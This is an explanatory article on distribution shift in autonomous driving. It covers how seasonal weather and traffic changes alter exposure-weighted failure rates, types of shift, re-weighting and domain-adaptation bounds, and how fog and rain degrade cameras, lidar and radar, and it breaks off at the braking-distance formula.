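# Distribution shift in operating environments: why changes in weather and traffic undo earlier validation

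## What does validation establish, and what can change afterwards?

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained and tested a system and the conditions in which it is used. The term comes from machine learning, where a distribution is the set of possible inputs and how often each occurs. A self-driving car's inputs are what its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) detect on the road. The mix of inputs changes when winter arrives, a street closes or delivery bikes become more common. A car that passed its tests in June will drive on wetter, darker roads in December, even though the car itself hasn't changed. How far the June results still apply depends on what the tests established.

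### How a driving system learns, and how its makers test it

A learned system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until its outputs fit recorded driving. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, does this. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that can run in a car in real time. The system is also trained in a simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions (reinforcement learning). On the road, a separate layer of software checks every path the network proposes.

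Testing usually starts with held-out data, which are recordings that engineers did not use to train the network. A network that finds the pedestrians in these recordings has done more than memorize its training set. But Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often treat training, test and run-time data as independent draws from the same distribution. If the held-out recordings come from the same streets and months as the training recordings, a good score is evidence about how the network performs on those streets in those months.

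An open-loop simulator replays a recording, so the surrounding traffic does what it did that day whatever the tested car does. In a closed-loop simulator, the other cars react when the tested car swerves or brakes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls plain replay insufficient because it lacks these reactions. Engineers can use simulation to stage rare and dangerous events as often as they like, but they also have to check the simulator itself. Waymo does this with data from road driving, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). A simulator checked only against last year's traffic therefore tests the car under last year's traffic conditions.

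On a closed course, a real vehicle with real sensors goes through staged situations under controlled conditions, while public roads add situations that nobody staged. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing specialists at nine companies in six countries. They concluded that simulation, proving grounds and public roads yield different kinds of evidence, none of which replaces the others. This is a small sample of the industry, and seven of the nine were recruited through existing contacts, but the same three settings appear in Waymo's 2020 document and in the draft worldwide rules that GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises.

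Waymo argues that nothing substitutes for miles driven with no human in the car, because human supervisors and simulators can make novel situations easier to handle without anyone noticing. Waymo benefits from this claim because it has more than 200 million such miles, but the reasoning seems sound. When a test driver takes over early, there is no record of what the car would have done next.

All of this is validation: gathering evidence, before or during use, that a system behaves acceptably in the conditions it is meant for. (Verification, which often shares a sentence with it, means checking that a system meets a written specification.)

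### Every result is a claim about a population of conditions

A test can show how often a car failed over certain conditions in certain proportions, but not that the car is safe without qualification. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the conditions are part of the claim itself. One of their examples is the reports that companies testing autonomous cars in California filed on disengagements, the moments when a car left autonomous mode. Developers chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies. A company that tested on quiet suburban streets could therefore report a lower rate than one that tested downtown, and the gap would reflect the streets as much as the cars. US federal crash reports have a more basic problem, since they count crashes without the miles driven, and a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash.

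Lin and colleagues call the missing quantity exposure, meaning the opportunity for an event to happen. For weather and traffic, it is more useful to define exposure narrowly, as the share of driving, flying or operating time spent in a given condition. Two cars with equal mileage can have very different exposure to fog.

The operational design domain (ODD) consists of the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. The usual wording, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), also covers time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. ISO (2022), the international standards body, drafted a catalogue of such conditions that includes junctions, lane markings, wind, rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles, illumination and other traffic. Aviation has also adopted the idea. In *Defining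 Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) stress that an ODD needs the relations between parameters as well as a permitted range for each. For instance, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility at the time. They add that such relations are almost impossible to write down in advance when they depend on something as complicated as weather.

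BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the target operational domain (TOD) as "Real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment." The TOD can include conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD). For example, a car designed for light rain may operate in a city that gets cloudbursts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* that the TOD is often broader than the ODD in practice.

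The operational envelope is the set of all combinations of conditions that the ODD allows, and it grows quickly as factors are added. Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, pairs three road types with day and night to get six combinations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use five factors (weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed) with two values each, which gives 32. Ten such factors would give 1,024. In shipping, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the operational envelope also includes what the human operators and the fallback systems can do.

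Testers check an envelope indirectly, using scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road or in the air. Christensen and colleagues break each scenario down into a series of snapshots called scenes. Their scenario of driving on a rainy night limits the time to between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., sets rain and cloud cover above zero, and leaves everything else open.

### Same conditions, different frequencies

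Two environments can contain the same conditions but differ in how often those conditions occur. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a case in which the city, its road network and the car stay fixed while the season changes. Few of the conditions are limited to one season; rain and darkness, for example, also occur in summer. But the change of season affects how often the car meets rain, wet roads, darkness, glare and dense traffic, and how often it meets several of them at once.

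Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the TOD as a distribution over scenarios, covering the conditions a system actually meets where it is deployed and how often each occurs. In their notation, a scenario Y follows the distribution P<sub>A</sub> in winter and P<sub>B</sub> in summer, with P<sub>A</sub> ≠ P<sub>B</sub>. In their example, which uses invented numbers, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. A car that fails more often in adverse scenarios will have a different overall failure rate in the two seasons, even if it handles each scenario the same way, so the TOD has to include frequencies. This definition is more useful than BSI's wording, which mentions only the conditions and, read literally, would give winter and summer the same TOD whenever both contain some rain and some darkness.

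The total variation distance is a simple measure of how far apart two such mixes are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each category. With two categories, adverse and other, the illustrative seasons are (0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05 apart. Splitting "adverse" into rain, glare and darkness can raise that figure but never lower it, so a coarse list of categories can make two environments look more alike than they are.

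### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers classify shifts by which part of the relation between input and correct answer has changed. Here x is the input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer or response. p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. The formulas below come from Hodge and colleagues.

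In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. One example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Weather can cause this shift when a month has far more fog than the training data. A pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, but the network was trained on few such examples. Traffic can cause it when a road that used to be half empty has a queue every morning. The right response to a stopped car ahead is the same, but the vehicle encounters more stopped cars, closer together.

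In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the way each class looks, stays the same. Suppose a network has to tell wet road from ice, and a certain dark shine is equally typical of both. If ice makes up 1 in 100 of such surfaces in October and 30 in 100 in January, the chance that the shine means ice rises from 1% to 30%. A network that learned October's proportions will therefore classify shiny surfaces as water too often in January. Similarly, a new cycle lane could raise the share of cyclists among road users, which would make a half-hidden shape behind a van more likely to be a cyclist. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with an entirely new class, but this does not fit their own formula well, because a class without earlier examples has no earlier appearance to hold constant.

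Concept shift means that p(y|x) changes while p(x) does not, so the same input now requires a different response. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives a weather example. German learner drivers memorise a rule to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. On a slippery road the maximum braking force drops, and a gap that was safe in clear weather may no longer be. A controller that reads only the gap and the two cars' speeds receives the same inputs in both conditions, although the right response is different. A traffic example would be a city banning right turns on red without putting up a sign at each junction. The light and the empty crossing look the same as they did the day before, but turning is now an offence.

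The braking example also shows that the type of shift depends on what information the system receives. If the controller receives a reading of road grip, its input changes in rain, so the same downpour counts as covariate shift. The ban on turning also counts as covariate shift once the car's map includes the rule.

### Four things that can happen to an environment

An engineer who has to decide which old tests to distrust will learn more from asking what changed in the operating environment than from the formulas.

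Sometimes conditions covered by the earlier tests become more common. When November brings more rain, the test results for rainy drives still apply, but the overall result gives those drives too little weight.

Known conditions can also combine in new ways that are easy to miss. Suppose that in each of two seasons, it rains in 10% of operating hours and is dark in 40%. Rain falls only by day in the first season and only after dark in the second. A report that lists rain and darkness separately would show no change, even though wet nights have gone from 0% to 10% of operating hours.

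A new condition may also appear that was absent from the training and test data. It may lie outside the ODD, as when a car developed for the European market encounters a Chinese traffic sign, an example given by Hodge and colleagues. New conditions can also arise within the ODD. For example, an ODD that allows for "other road users" in general includes a type of scooter that went on sale after data collection ended, even though no earlier validation result covers it.

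Finally, the right response can change while the scene looks the same, as with the ban on turning. This is called concept shift, and a check that only compares new images with earlier ones will not detect it.

Real events usually involve more than one of these. Hodge and colleagues give another example, in which a bridge closes and a car has to take the tunnel under the river. The light, the road layout and perhaps the rules then all change within a minute.

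### Changes to the system, and failures with no shift at all

A change in the environment gives the same software, sensors and vehicle a different mix of inputs. A software update, a retrained network or a new camera changes the system itself, which may then behave differently even on the same inputs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include both kinds of change under "context", since either can make old evidence less relevant.

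Operators do not always treat changes to the system separately from changes to its environment. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a single readiness analysis, with twelve acceptance criteria, for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. The changes also tend to happen together. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), when the company enters a new city it compares the system's driving with a proven baseline and, where needed, refines the software for local peculiarities. This is sensible, but if the crash rate then changes, it takes further work to tell whether the city or the software is responsible. Worn hardware is also hard to classify. Hodge and colleagues count blurred cameras and degraded sensor mountings among the causes of covariate shift, because the data change even though the road does not.

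A failure inside the ODD may also be caused by a design error rather than a shift. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to distinguish two such errors, both present at release. A rare sign may appear in so few training images that the network never learns it, which is a fault in the data. Or the developers may choose training settings that give the best overall score but leave the network unable to detect one particular sign, which is a fault in how they built the model.

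A failure is due to distribution shift only if it would have been less frequent under the mix of conditions in the original tests. If it would have been just as frequent, then the tests missed it or the developers accepted it, and the weather that day does not explain it. For example, a car that brakes too late for cyclists at noon on a dry street, in the city where its makers tested it, has a design error even if the city's traffic has changed since.

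## Why can a test result stop holding when the system has not changed?

A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic: the same input always produces the same output, so an image that it gets wrong today it will also get wrong next year. If it has a failure probability at all, the chance must lie in which inputs arrive. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a network f by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that f gets wrong:

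Pr(failure) = Σ<sub>x</sub> 1<sub>f</sub>(x) · Pr(x)

Here 1<sub>f</sub>(x) equals 1 if f gives the wrong answer to input x and 0 if it gives the right one, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. The first factor depends on the network and the second on the world. If it rains more, Pr(x) changes and so does the sum, even though the network has not changed.

### The overall failure rate is an average

Nobody can list every possible camera image, so testers group inputs into conditions, such as clear weather or rain at night. Let e<sub>c</sub> be the exposure to condition c, and r<sub>c</sub> the failure rate while that condition lasts. Adding up Pai's sum one condition at a time gives the overall failure rate R:

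R = Σ<sub>c</sub> e<sub>c</sub> · r<sub>c</sub>

The table below works through an invented example. "Rain" means rain by day, and the failure rates are the same in both periods.

| Condition | Failures per million miles | Exposure during tests | Contribution | Exposure later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Rain | 5 | 9% | 0.45 | 24% | 1.20 |
| Night rain | 40 | 1% | 0.40 | 6% | 2.40 |
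| All driving | | 100% | **1.75** | 100% | **4.30** |

The car now fails about two and a half times as often per mile, although its failure rate in each condition has not changed since the tests. The share of failures caused by night rain has risen from 23% to 56%. The figure of 1.75 was correct only for the earlier mix of driving conditions.

Suppose that 0.1% of driving moves from clear weather to a condition the tests never included, such as thick wildfire smoke, in which the car fails 2,000 times per million miles. Smoke adds 0.001 × 2,000 = 2.0 failures per million miles to the total, while the clear-weather contribution falls from 0.70 to 0.699. The overall rate reaches about 6.3, and nearly a third of all failures now happen in smoke.

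Software engineers used this kind of sum before learned driving systems existed. They call the mix of demands on a program its operational profile, a term for which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites Musa (1993). *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) divides a program's inputs into subdomains, weights each subdomain's failure probability by the profile, and recalculates the risk when the environment changes the profile.

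In aviation, a safety target can depend on how often an aircraft encounters what a system must detect. Pai's example is a detector that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety analysis allows 4 failures in 10,000 flights, and Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, assuming that an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. If airports put up more signs and the average rose to four, the limit would fall to 1 in 10,000 by the same reasoning. An unchanged detector that had barely met the old target would then miss the new one.

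A weakness of the sum is that r<sub>c</sub> stays constant only while the mix inside condition c does. "Rain" covers both drizzle and cloudbursts. If cloudbursts become a larger part of the rain, the failure rate in "rain" goes up and the table is out of date even if the exposures are right. Narrower conditions help. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of urban, daytime driving in dry conditions, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. But each narrower condition contains fewer miles, so its failure rate is less certain.

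Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with a different loss of detail. They consider a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. A log that records only "failure" does not show which kind occurred, and they find that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. A change in traffic makes this worse. A busier road requires braking more often, so the monitor has more chances to miss a needed stop, and an engineer can adjust for that only if the log counts misses separately from false alarms.

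### Re-weighting old results

An engineer who knows both mixes can convert old results to the new one. The method is called importance weighting, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits it to Shimodaira (2000). Each old result counts in proportion to how much more common its condition has become:

w(c) = new exposure to c / old exposure to c

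In the invented example, a clear-weather result gets a weight of 70/90, or about 0.78. A rain result gets 24/9, or about 2.67, and a night-rain result gets 6. Suppose the tests covered 20 million miles and produced exactly the expected 18 failures in clear weather, 9 in rain and 8 in night rain. After weighting, these count as 14, 24 and 48. The total of 86 failures over 20 million miles is 4.3 per million, which matches the figure in the table without any additional driving.

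*Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains that under label shift, the weight of each old result depends only on the correct answer. In the earlier example of shiny road surfaces, the share of ice rose from 1% to 30%, so each old result on ice counts 30 times and each one on water about 0.7 times.

The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if engineers repeated the tests many times, but they usually run them once. A count of night-rain failures that averages 8 can easily come out as 5 or 11. Since each of these failures counts six times, the weighted estimate would then be 3.4 or 5.2 per million, while the unweighted rate would be 1.6 or 1.9.

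The problem quickly gets worse as a condition becomes rarer in the tests. If only 0.01% of the test miles had been in night rain, the expected number of failures in those 2,000 miles would have been 0.08. The testers would most likely have seen none, and the weighted estimate would have left out the largest part of the new failure rate. If they had seen one, it would have counted as 600. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes the same problem in training, where a single example with a huge weight can dominate the result. The known guarantees for weighting require the average squared weight to be finite, and according to the paper, this requirement is often not met in practice.

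The weights used to adjust test results to a new mix of conditions have a maximum when the conditions form a short list, but they may have none when a condition varies continuously, as rain intensity does. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes such cases as quite common, and in its simulations the plain, unweighted estimator could do better than corrected ones even when the correction used the true density ratio. Re-weighting is therefore not a safe default, especially for an engineer who has to estimate the new mix from weather records and vehicle logs.

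Re-weighting can't account for wildfire smoke, because its old exposure is zero. The ratio is undefined, and the tests contain no smoke result to multiply. Weighting the other three conditions gives a rate of 4.3 per million, but the true rate is 6.3. The only sign of the problem is that the weighted results cover just 99.9% of the new driving, which is visible only if someone has recorded smoke as a separate condition.

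*Collective Risk Minimization* fills such gaps with an assumption. It estimates a subdomain's contribution to risk as p/(2 + t), where p is the subdomain's share of use and t is the number of tests the program has passed there. The estimated failure probability in that subdomain is therefore one half with no tests and 1 in 1,000 after 998. Bayesian methods for reusing old evidence need a starting estimate, and one half is cautious, but it is chosen in advance and contains no information about smoke.

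Importance weighting also fails under concept shift. After right turns on red are banned at some junctions, the old results from those junctions include turns that were scored as successes but would now be wrong, and no weight can correct those scores.

### A ceiling on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set an upper limit on the new error instead of estimating it. They consider a classifier h that gives yes-or-no answers, for example whether an image contains a pedestrian. The source domain S is where the training and test data come from, and the target domain T is where people will use the classifier. H is the set of all classifiers that training could have produced. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

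ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d̂<sub>HΔH</sub> + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

| Term | Meaning | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| ε<sub>S</sub>(h) | How often h is wrong in the source domain | Labelled source data |
| ½ d̂<sub>HΔH</sub> | How different the two domains look to classifiers of this kind | Unlabelled data from both |
| The square-root term | Allowance for having only m′ unlabelled samples from each domain | None beyond the sample size; it also depends on d, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are |
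| λ | Lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can reach | Labels from both domains |

The divergence d<sub>HΔH</sub> is based on how often two classifiers in H disagree with each other. Half the divergence is the largest change in that rate between source images and target images, over all possible pairs of classifiers. To estimate distances of this kind, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it does no better than guessing, the domains look alike to classifiers of that kind. The training requires no class labels, since the folder each image came from shows whether it is a source or target image.

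λ is the term that nobody can measure without labels from the new domain, and it is also where concept shift enters. The ban on right turns leaves the images unchanged, so the divergence is zero. The old error may be tiny. But if the right answer has flipped for 2% of the images, every classifier is wrong about those images either before the ban or after it, and λ is at least 0.02.

Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases where adapting a classifier makes sense. This is a weaker assumption than the one behind importance weighting, because the labelling rule may differ between the domains as long as some classifier does well in both. A small labelled sample from the new domain reduces the dependence on this assumption. If training gives the new labels a share α of the total weight, the gap between the weighted error and the true error in the new domain is at most an amount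 proportional to 1 − α.

Even with a known λ, the bound would rarely show whether a car is safe. For classifiers with d = 1,000 and a million unlabelled images from each domain, the square-root term alone is 0.68 at δ = 0.05, and an error rate can't exceed 1. Large networks typically have a far higher d. A simpler bound in the same paper replaces the divergence with twice the total variation distance between the domains. For the two mixes in the table, that distance is at least 0.20. If each mile counts as one trial, the simpler bound therefore allows a rise of at least 400,000 failures per million miles, while the actual rise was 2.55. The bound is correct but loose, because it has to cover every possible classifier, including one that fails on every mile of night rain. In practice, it is useful for showing which kinds of data are missing.

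### Equal scores, different networks

An overall failure rate says little about rare conditions. A second invented network fails 1.3 times per million miles in clear weather, 5 times in rain and 13 times in night rain. With the mix of conditions in the tests, its overall rate is 1.75, the same as the first network's, so a company that compared only the overall rates would have no reason to prefer either. With the later mix, its rate rises to about 2.9, while the first network's rises to 4.3.

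D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that real training procedures are underspecified, meaning that the same procedure could return many different networks with about the same held-out score. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting numbers, determine which one it returns.

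In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones. Thirty copies of a larger model, trained first on a much bigger collection, averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs and scored within about 0.1 points of each other, but their scores spread by 1.9 points when the contrast was drastically reduced.

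The seed had less effect on overall accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The ResNet copies averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The shift itself lowered accuracy by about 50 points, ignoring that ObjectNet covers fewer kinds of object. The seed mattered more for individual images, with two copies disagreeing on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

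A medical experiment in the same paper is closer to a change of sensor on a car. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the seed. The networks' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. A network is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two of the ten were almost equally well calibrated on all four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed clearly on the fifth.

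D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault that the training data make inevitable. One earlier network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any network that made the best use of those images would have relied on the ink, because the ink predicted cancer in them. With underspecification, the training procedure could return a good network but may return a different one. A larger held-out set drawn from the same conditions would not tell the two apart. Tests under changed conditions might, if the testers pick the right changes.

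### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

An ordinary test score can still help predict which models will do better in new conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. The points lay close to a line, so models that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too. This held for variants of ImageNet, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras, and the fit was tighter than existing theory predicted. The fit was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

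The two findings are compatible because D'Amour and colleagues compared networks whose scores differed by a fraction of a point, while Miller and colleagues compared networks of very different quality. A line can fit the full set of points without helping to choose between two networks with nearly equal scores. For language models, the linear pattern is familiar enough that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) calls it trivial and removes it statistically before comparing different kinds of shift.

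In a later paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question what the line is evidence for. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, which are features, such as the ink marks, that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. They show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the benchmarks they audited still show the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks do not contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

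*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches shifted benchmark data for a subset in which models that are more accurate on ordinary data do worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on ordinary data and on shifted data was 0.86 over all images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. For wildlife cameras, the algorithm found such subsets covering up to a quarter of the images, including infrared pictures and animals that were half hidden. For a set of drawings and photographs, the subset it found covered only 6%.

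An algorithm that looks for bad cases tends to find some, so these percentages do not measure how often a user would meet one. But the search was not pure cherry-picking, because the correlations come from models that played no part in choosing the images, random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images showed almost none. The preprint said that combining different kinds of images often produces the line, while the final conference version says only that it "can".

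Other experiments have produced the reversal on purpose. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative, and that larger datasets do not fix this and may make it worse. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared standard training with a method designed to find features that work in several environments, using nine text-classification set-ups. Standard training scored 2.2 to 11.7 points higher on ordinary tests in every set-up, but 6.9 to 58.1 points lower when the experimenters reversed the shortcut.

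*TS-Fault* (2026) ranks 21 time-series forecasting models by accuracy on clean data and by robustness to faults, and reports a negative correlation between the two rankings (−0.544). The model that ranked third on clean data ranked last in robustness. The measure may explain part of this. Robustness was ranked by relative loss of accuracy, and the same added error is a larger relative loss for a model whose error was small at the start. Ranking the models by average error under faults changed the order considerably, but the paper reached the same conclusion.

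Rankings hold up better in driving data, but scores fall further. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes only and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Only third and fourth place swapped in the ranking. But the detectors kept between 69% and 80% of their clear-weather score on average, and at night they lost 50% to 63% of it. The adverse scenes come from a different dataset, so the scores may differ for reasons other than weather and light. Three of the five detectors lost nothing in fog, which suggests that those scenes were easier in some other respect.

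The ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between two detectors, but judging whether a car is safe requires the failure rate itself. A detector can stay in first place while missing far more pedestrians than before. Some methods try to estimate the new accuracy without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of models agree with each other on the new data, and works best where ordinary and shifted accuracy also lie on a line. *ALSA* (2025) kept its error below 10% on every dataset tested, whereas each older method exceeded that on at least one. The paper states that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions, which is expected because λ cannot be measured. An error of several percentage points is also far too large for estimating the rate of failures that occur a few times in a million miles.

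### When many vehicles need help at once

The exposure-weighted sum is also valid only if the failure rate in a condition doesn't depend on how many vehicles are in that condition at the same time. This is a reasonable assumption for cars that rely only on their own sensors and software, but not for cars that share a resource, such as a remote support centre.

Imagine a fleet of driverless cars that ask remote staff for confirmation before they cross a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. The numbers here are invented. In testing, one car at a time approaches a dark junction, sends its request, gets an answer within seconds and drives on. The staff can clear 40 requests a minute. One evening a large power cut hits the city and 60 requests arrive every minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. At 40 a minute, a car that asks now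 will wait 15 minutes for its answer. More generally, if a requests arrive per minute and staff clear s of them, with a greater than s, the delay after t minutes is

delay = (a − s) · t / s

Each car still recognises the dark lights and sends its request, and the staff still give the right answers, but cars now wait at junctions for a quarter of an hour, where they may block other traffic. If requests fall to 20 a minute once power returns, the staff still need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog. Waymo's fleet had this kind of surge in requests during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

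Nobody could have foreseen the queue from exposure figures. Half an hour at 60 requests a minute makes 1,800 requests. Spread over a year, that is about five a day, which the staff could answer without a queue. The share of driving time that begins at dark junctions is the same in both cases. Salako and Muhammad concede that treating successive demands as independent is only approximate even for one vehicle's decisions, and for a fleet in a power cut it is plainly false. Even ten thousand tests with one car at a time would all have passed, because none would have sent the staff more than 40 requests in a minute.

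## How does weather degrade perception and control?

Fog, rain and darkness usually have higher failure rates than clear daylight in the exposure-weighted sum, partly because less of the useful light reaches the sensors. Tyres also grip a wet or icy road less well, so a car needs more room to stop even if its sensors work perfectly. Better training can help the car cope with the loss of light, within physical limits, but it can't restore the tyres' grip.

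### How fog weakens a signal

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of whatever light is left, so the share t that survives a distance d falls exponentially:

t = e<sup>−βd</sup>

The extinction coefficient β is larger in thicker fog. A camera also receives daylight that the droplets scatter towards it, which is why fog looks white. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, combine the two effects in the standard formula for the brightness I of a pixel:

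I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

J is the brightness in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands just in front of a pale wall. The fog adds nearly the same amount of light to the coat and the wall, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks to t times its clear-air value.

Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to a fixed share of its clear-air value, traditionally 2%. A visibility of 100 metres therefore means that e<sup>−100β</sup> = 0.02, so the extinction coefficient β is about 0.039 per metre. At 50 metres, a camera keeps e<sup>−1.96</sup>, or about 14%, of the contrast. A lidar pulse has to travel the 50 metres out and back, so it returns with e<sup>−3.91</sup>, or about 2%, of its clear-air strength.

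| Distance to object, in fog with 100 m visibility | Contrast left for a camera | Strength left in a lidar pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 38% | 14% |
| 50 m | 14% | 2% |
| 100 m | 2% | 0.04% |

Panwar and colleagues and Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use a different convention from some other fog research, defining visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. A visibility of 100 metres then means a thinner fog. At 50 metres, the camera keeps 22% of the contrast and the lidar pulse keeps 5% of its strength.

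Fog also creates false lidar returns, because droplets near the sensor reflect part of the pulse back. Mohamed and Huang simulate this by computing two echoes for every lidar point, one from the object and one from the fog. If the fog's echo is stronger, they move the point to the nearer position where that echo peaks, which replaces the real object in the data with a false one closer to the sensor.

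In fog, the light a lidar receives may still contain an object's echo. *Fog-FWL* (2026) explains that ordinary lidar turns the signal into points by keeping its peaks, which discards the faint echo of a car behind the fog. A full-waveform lidar records the whole signal before that step. Researchers have had little data to test how much this helps. *Fog-FWL* contains 7,527 frames recorded in real fog and is 579 times larger than the only earlier dataset, which implies that the earlier one had 13 frames.

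Bad weather degrades radar relatively little. Panwar and colleagues point out that a 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, while fog droplets measure 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres, so the waves pass through fog with almost no loss. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, and heavy rain does weaken radar, but over ordinary road distances it does so far less than dense fog weakens lidar. However, radar gives a much coarser picture than lidar or a camera.

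### Rain, snow, glare and dirt

Some weather affects the sensor itself. Gordon (2026), in *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?*, describes droplets that block camera lenses and road spray that distorts laser pulses. Waymo has responded with customized wipers, imaging radar and live weather maps that help its cars avoid flash floods. A drop or a splash of mud on a lens hides the same part of every image until something removes it, so, unlike in fog, driving closer to an object doesn't make it easier to see.

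Low sun can drive a camera's pixels to their maximum value, which erases the outlines of objects in that part of the image. Sunlight does not affect radar this way. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (2026) uses a benchmark of real scenes from fixed outdoor cameras, in which blur makes up 29% of the degradations and glare 13%. The organisers chose that mix for a competition, so the percentages do not estimate how often drivers encounter blur or glare.

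Water also changes how the road looks. A thin film acts as a mirror, so a camera records upside-down copies of headlights and traffic lights. A lidar pulse that strikes the film at a shallow angle mostly bounces forward, away from the sensor, and leaves a gap in the data where the road should be. Painted lane markings often contain glass beads that reflect headlights back towards the car. When water covers the beads, the lines fade at night, and snow can hide them entirely.

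Networks have particular trouble with road, pavement and grass because these surfaces have no distinctive shape. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, networks rely heavily on texture to recognise them, and bad weather alters the texture. Wet pavement can look like road, and snow makes pavements and open ground hard to tell apart. A car could therefore mistake a surface where people walk for one it may drive on.

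### Why braking distance grows

A car that brakes at the limit of its grip needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

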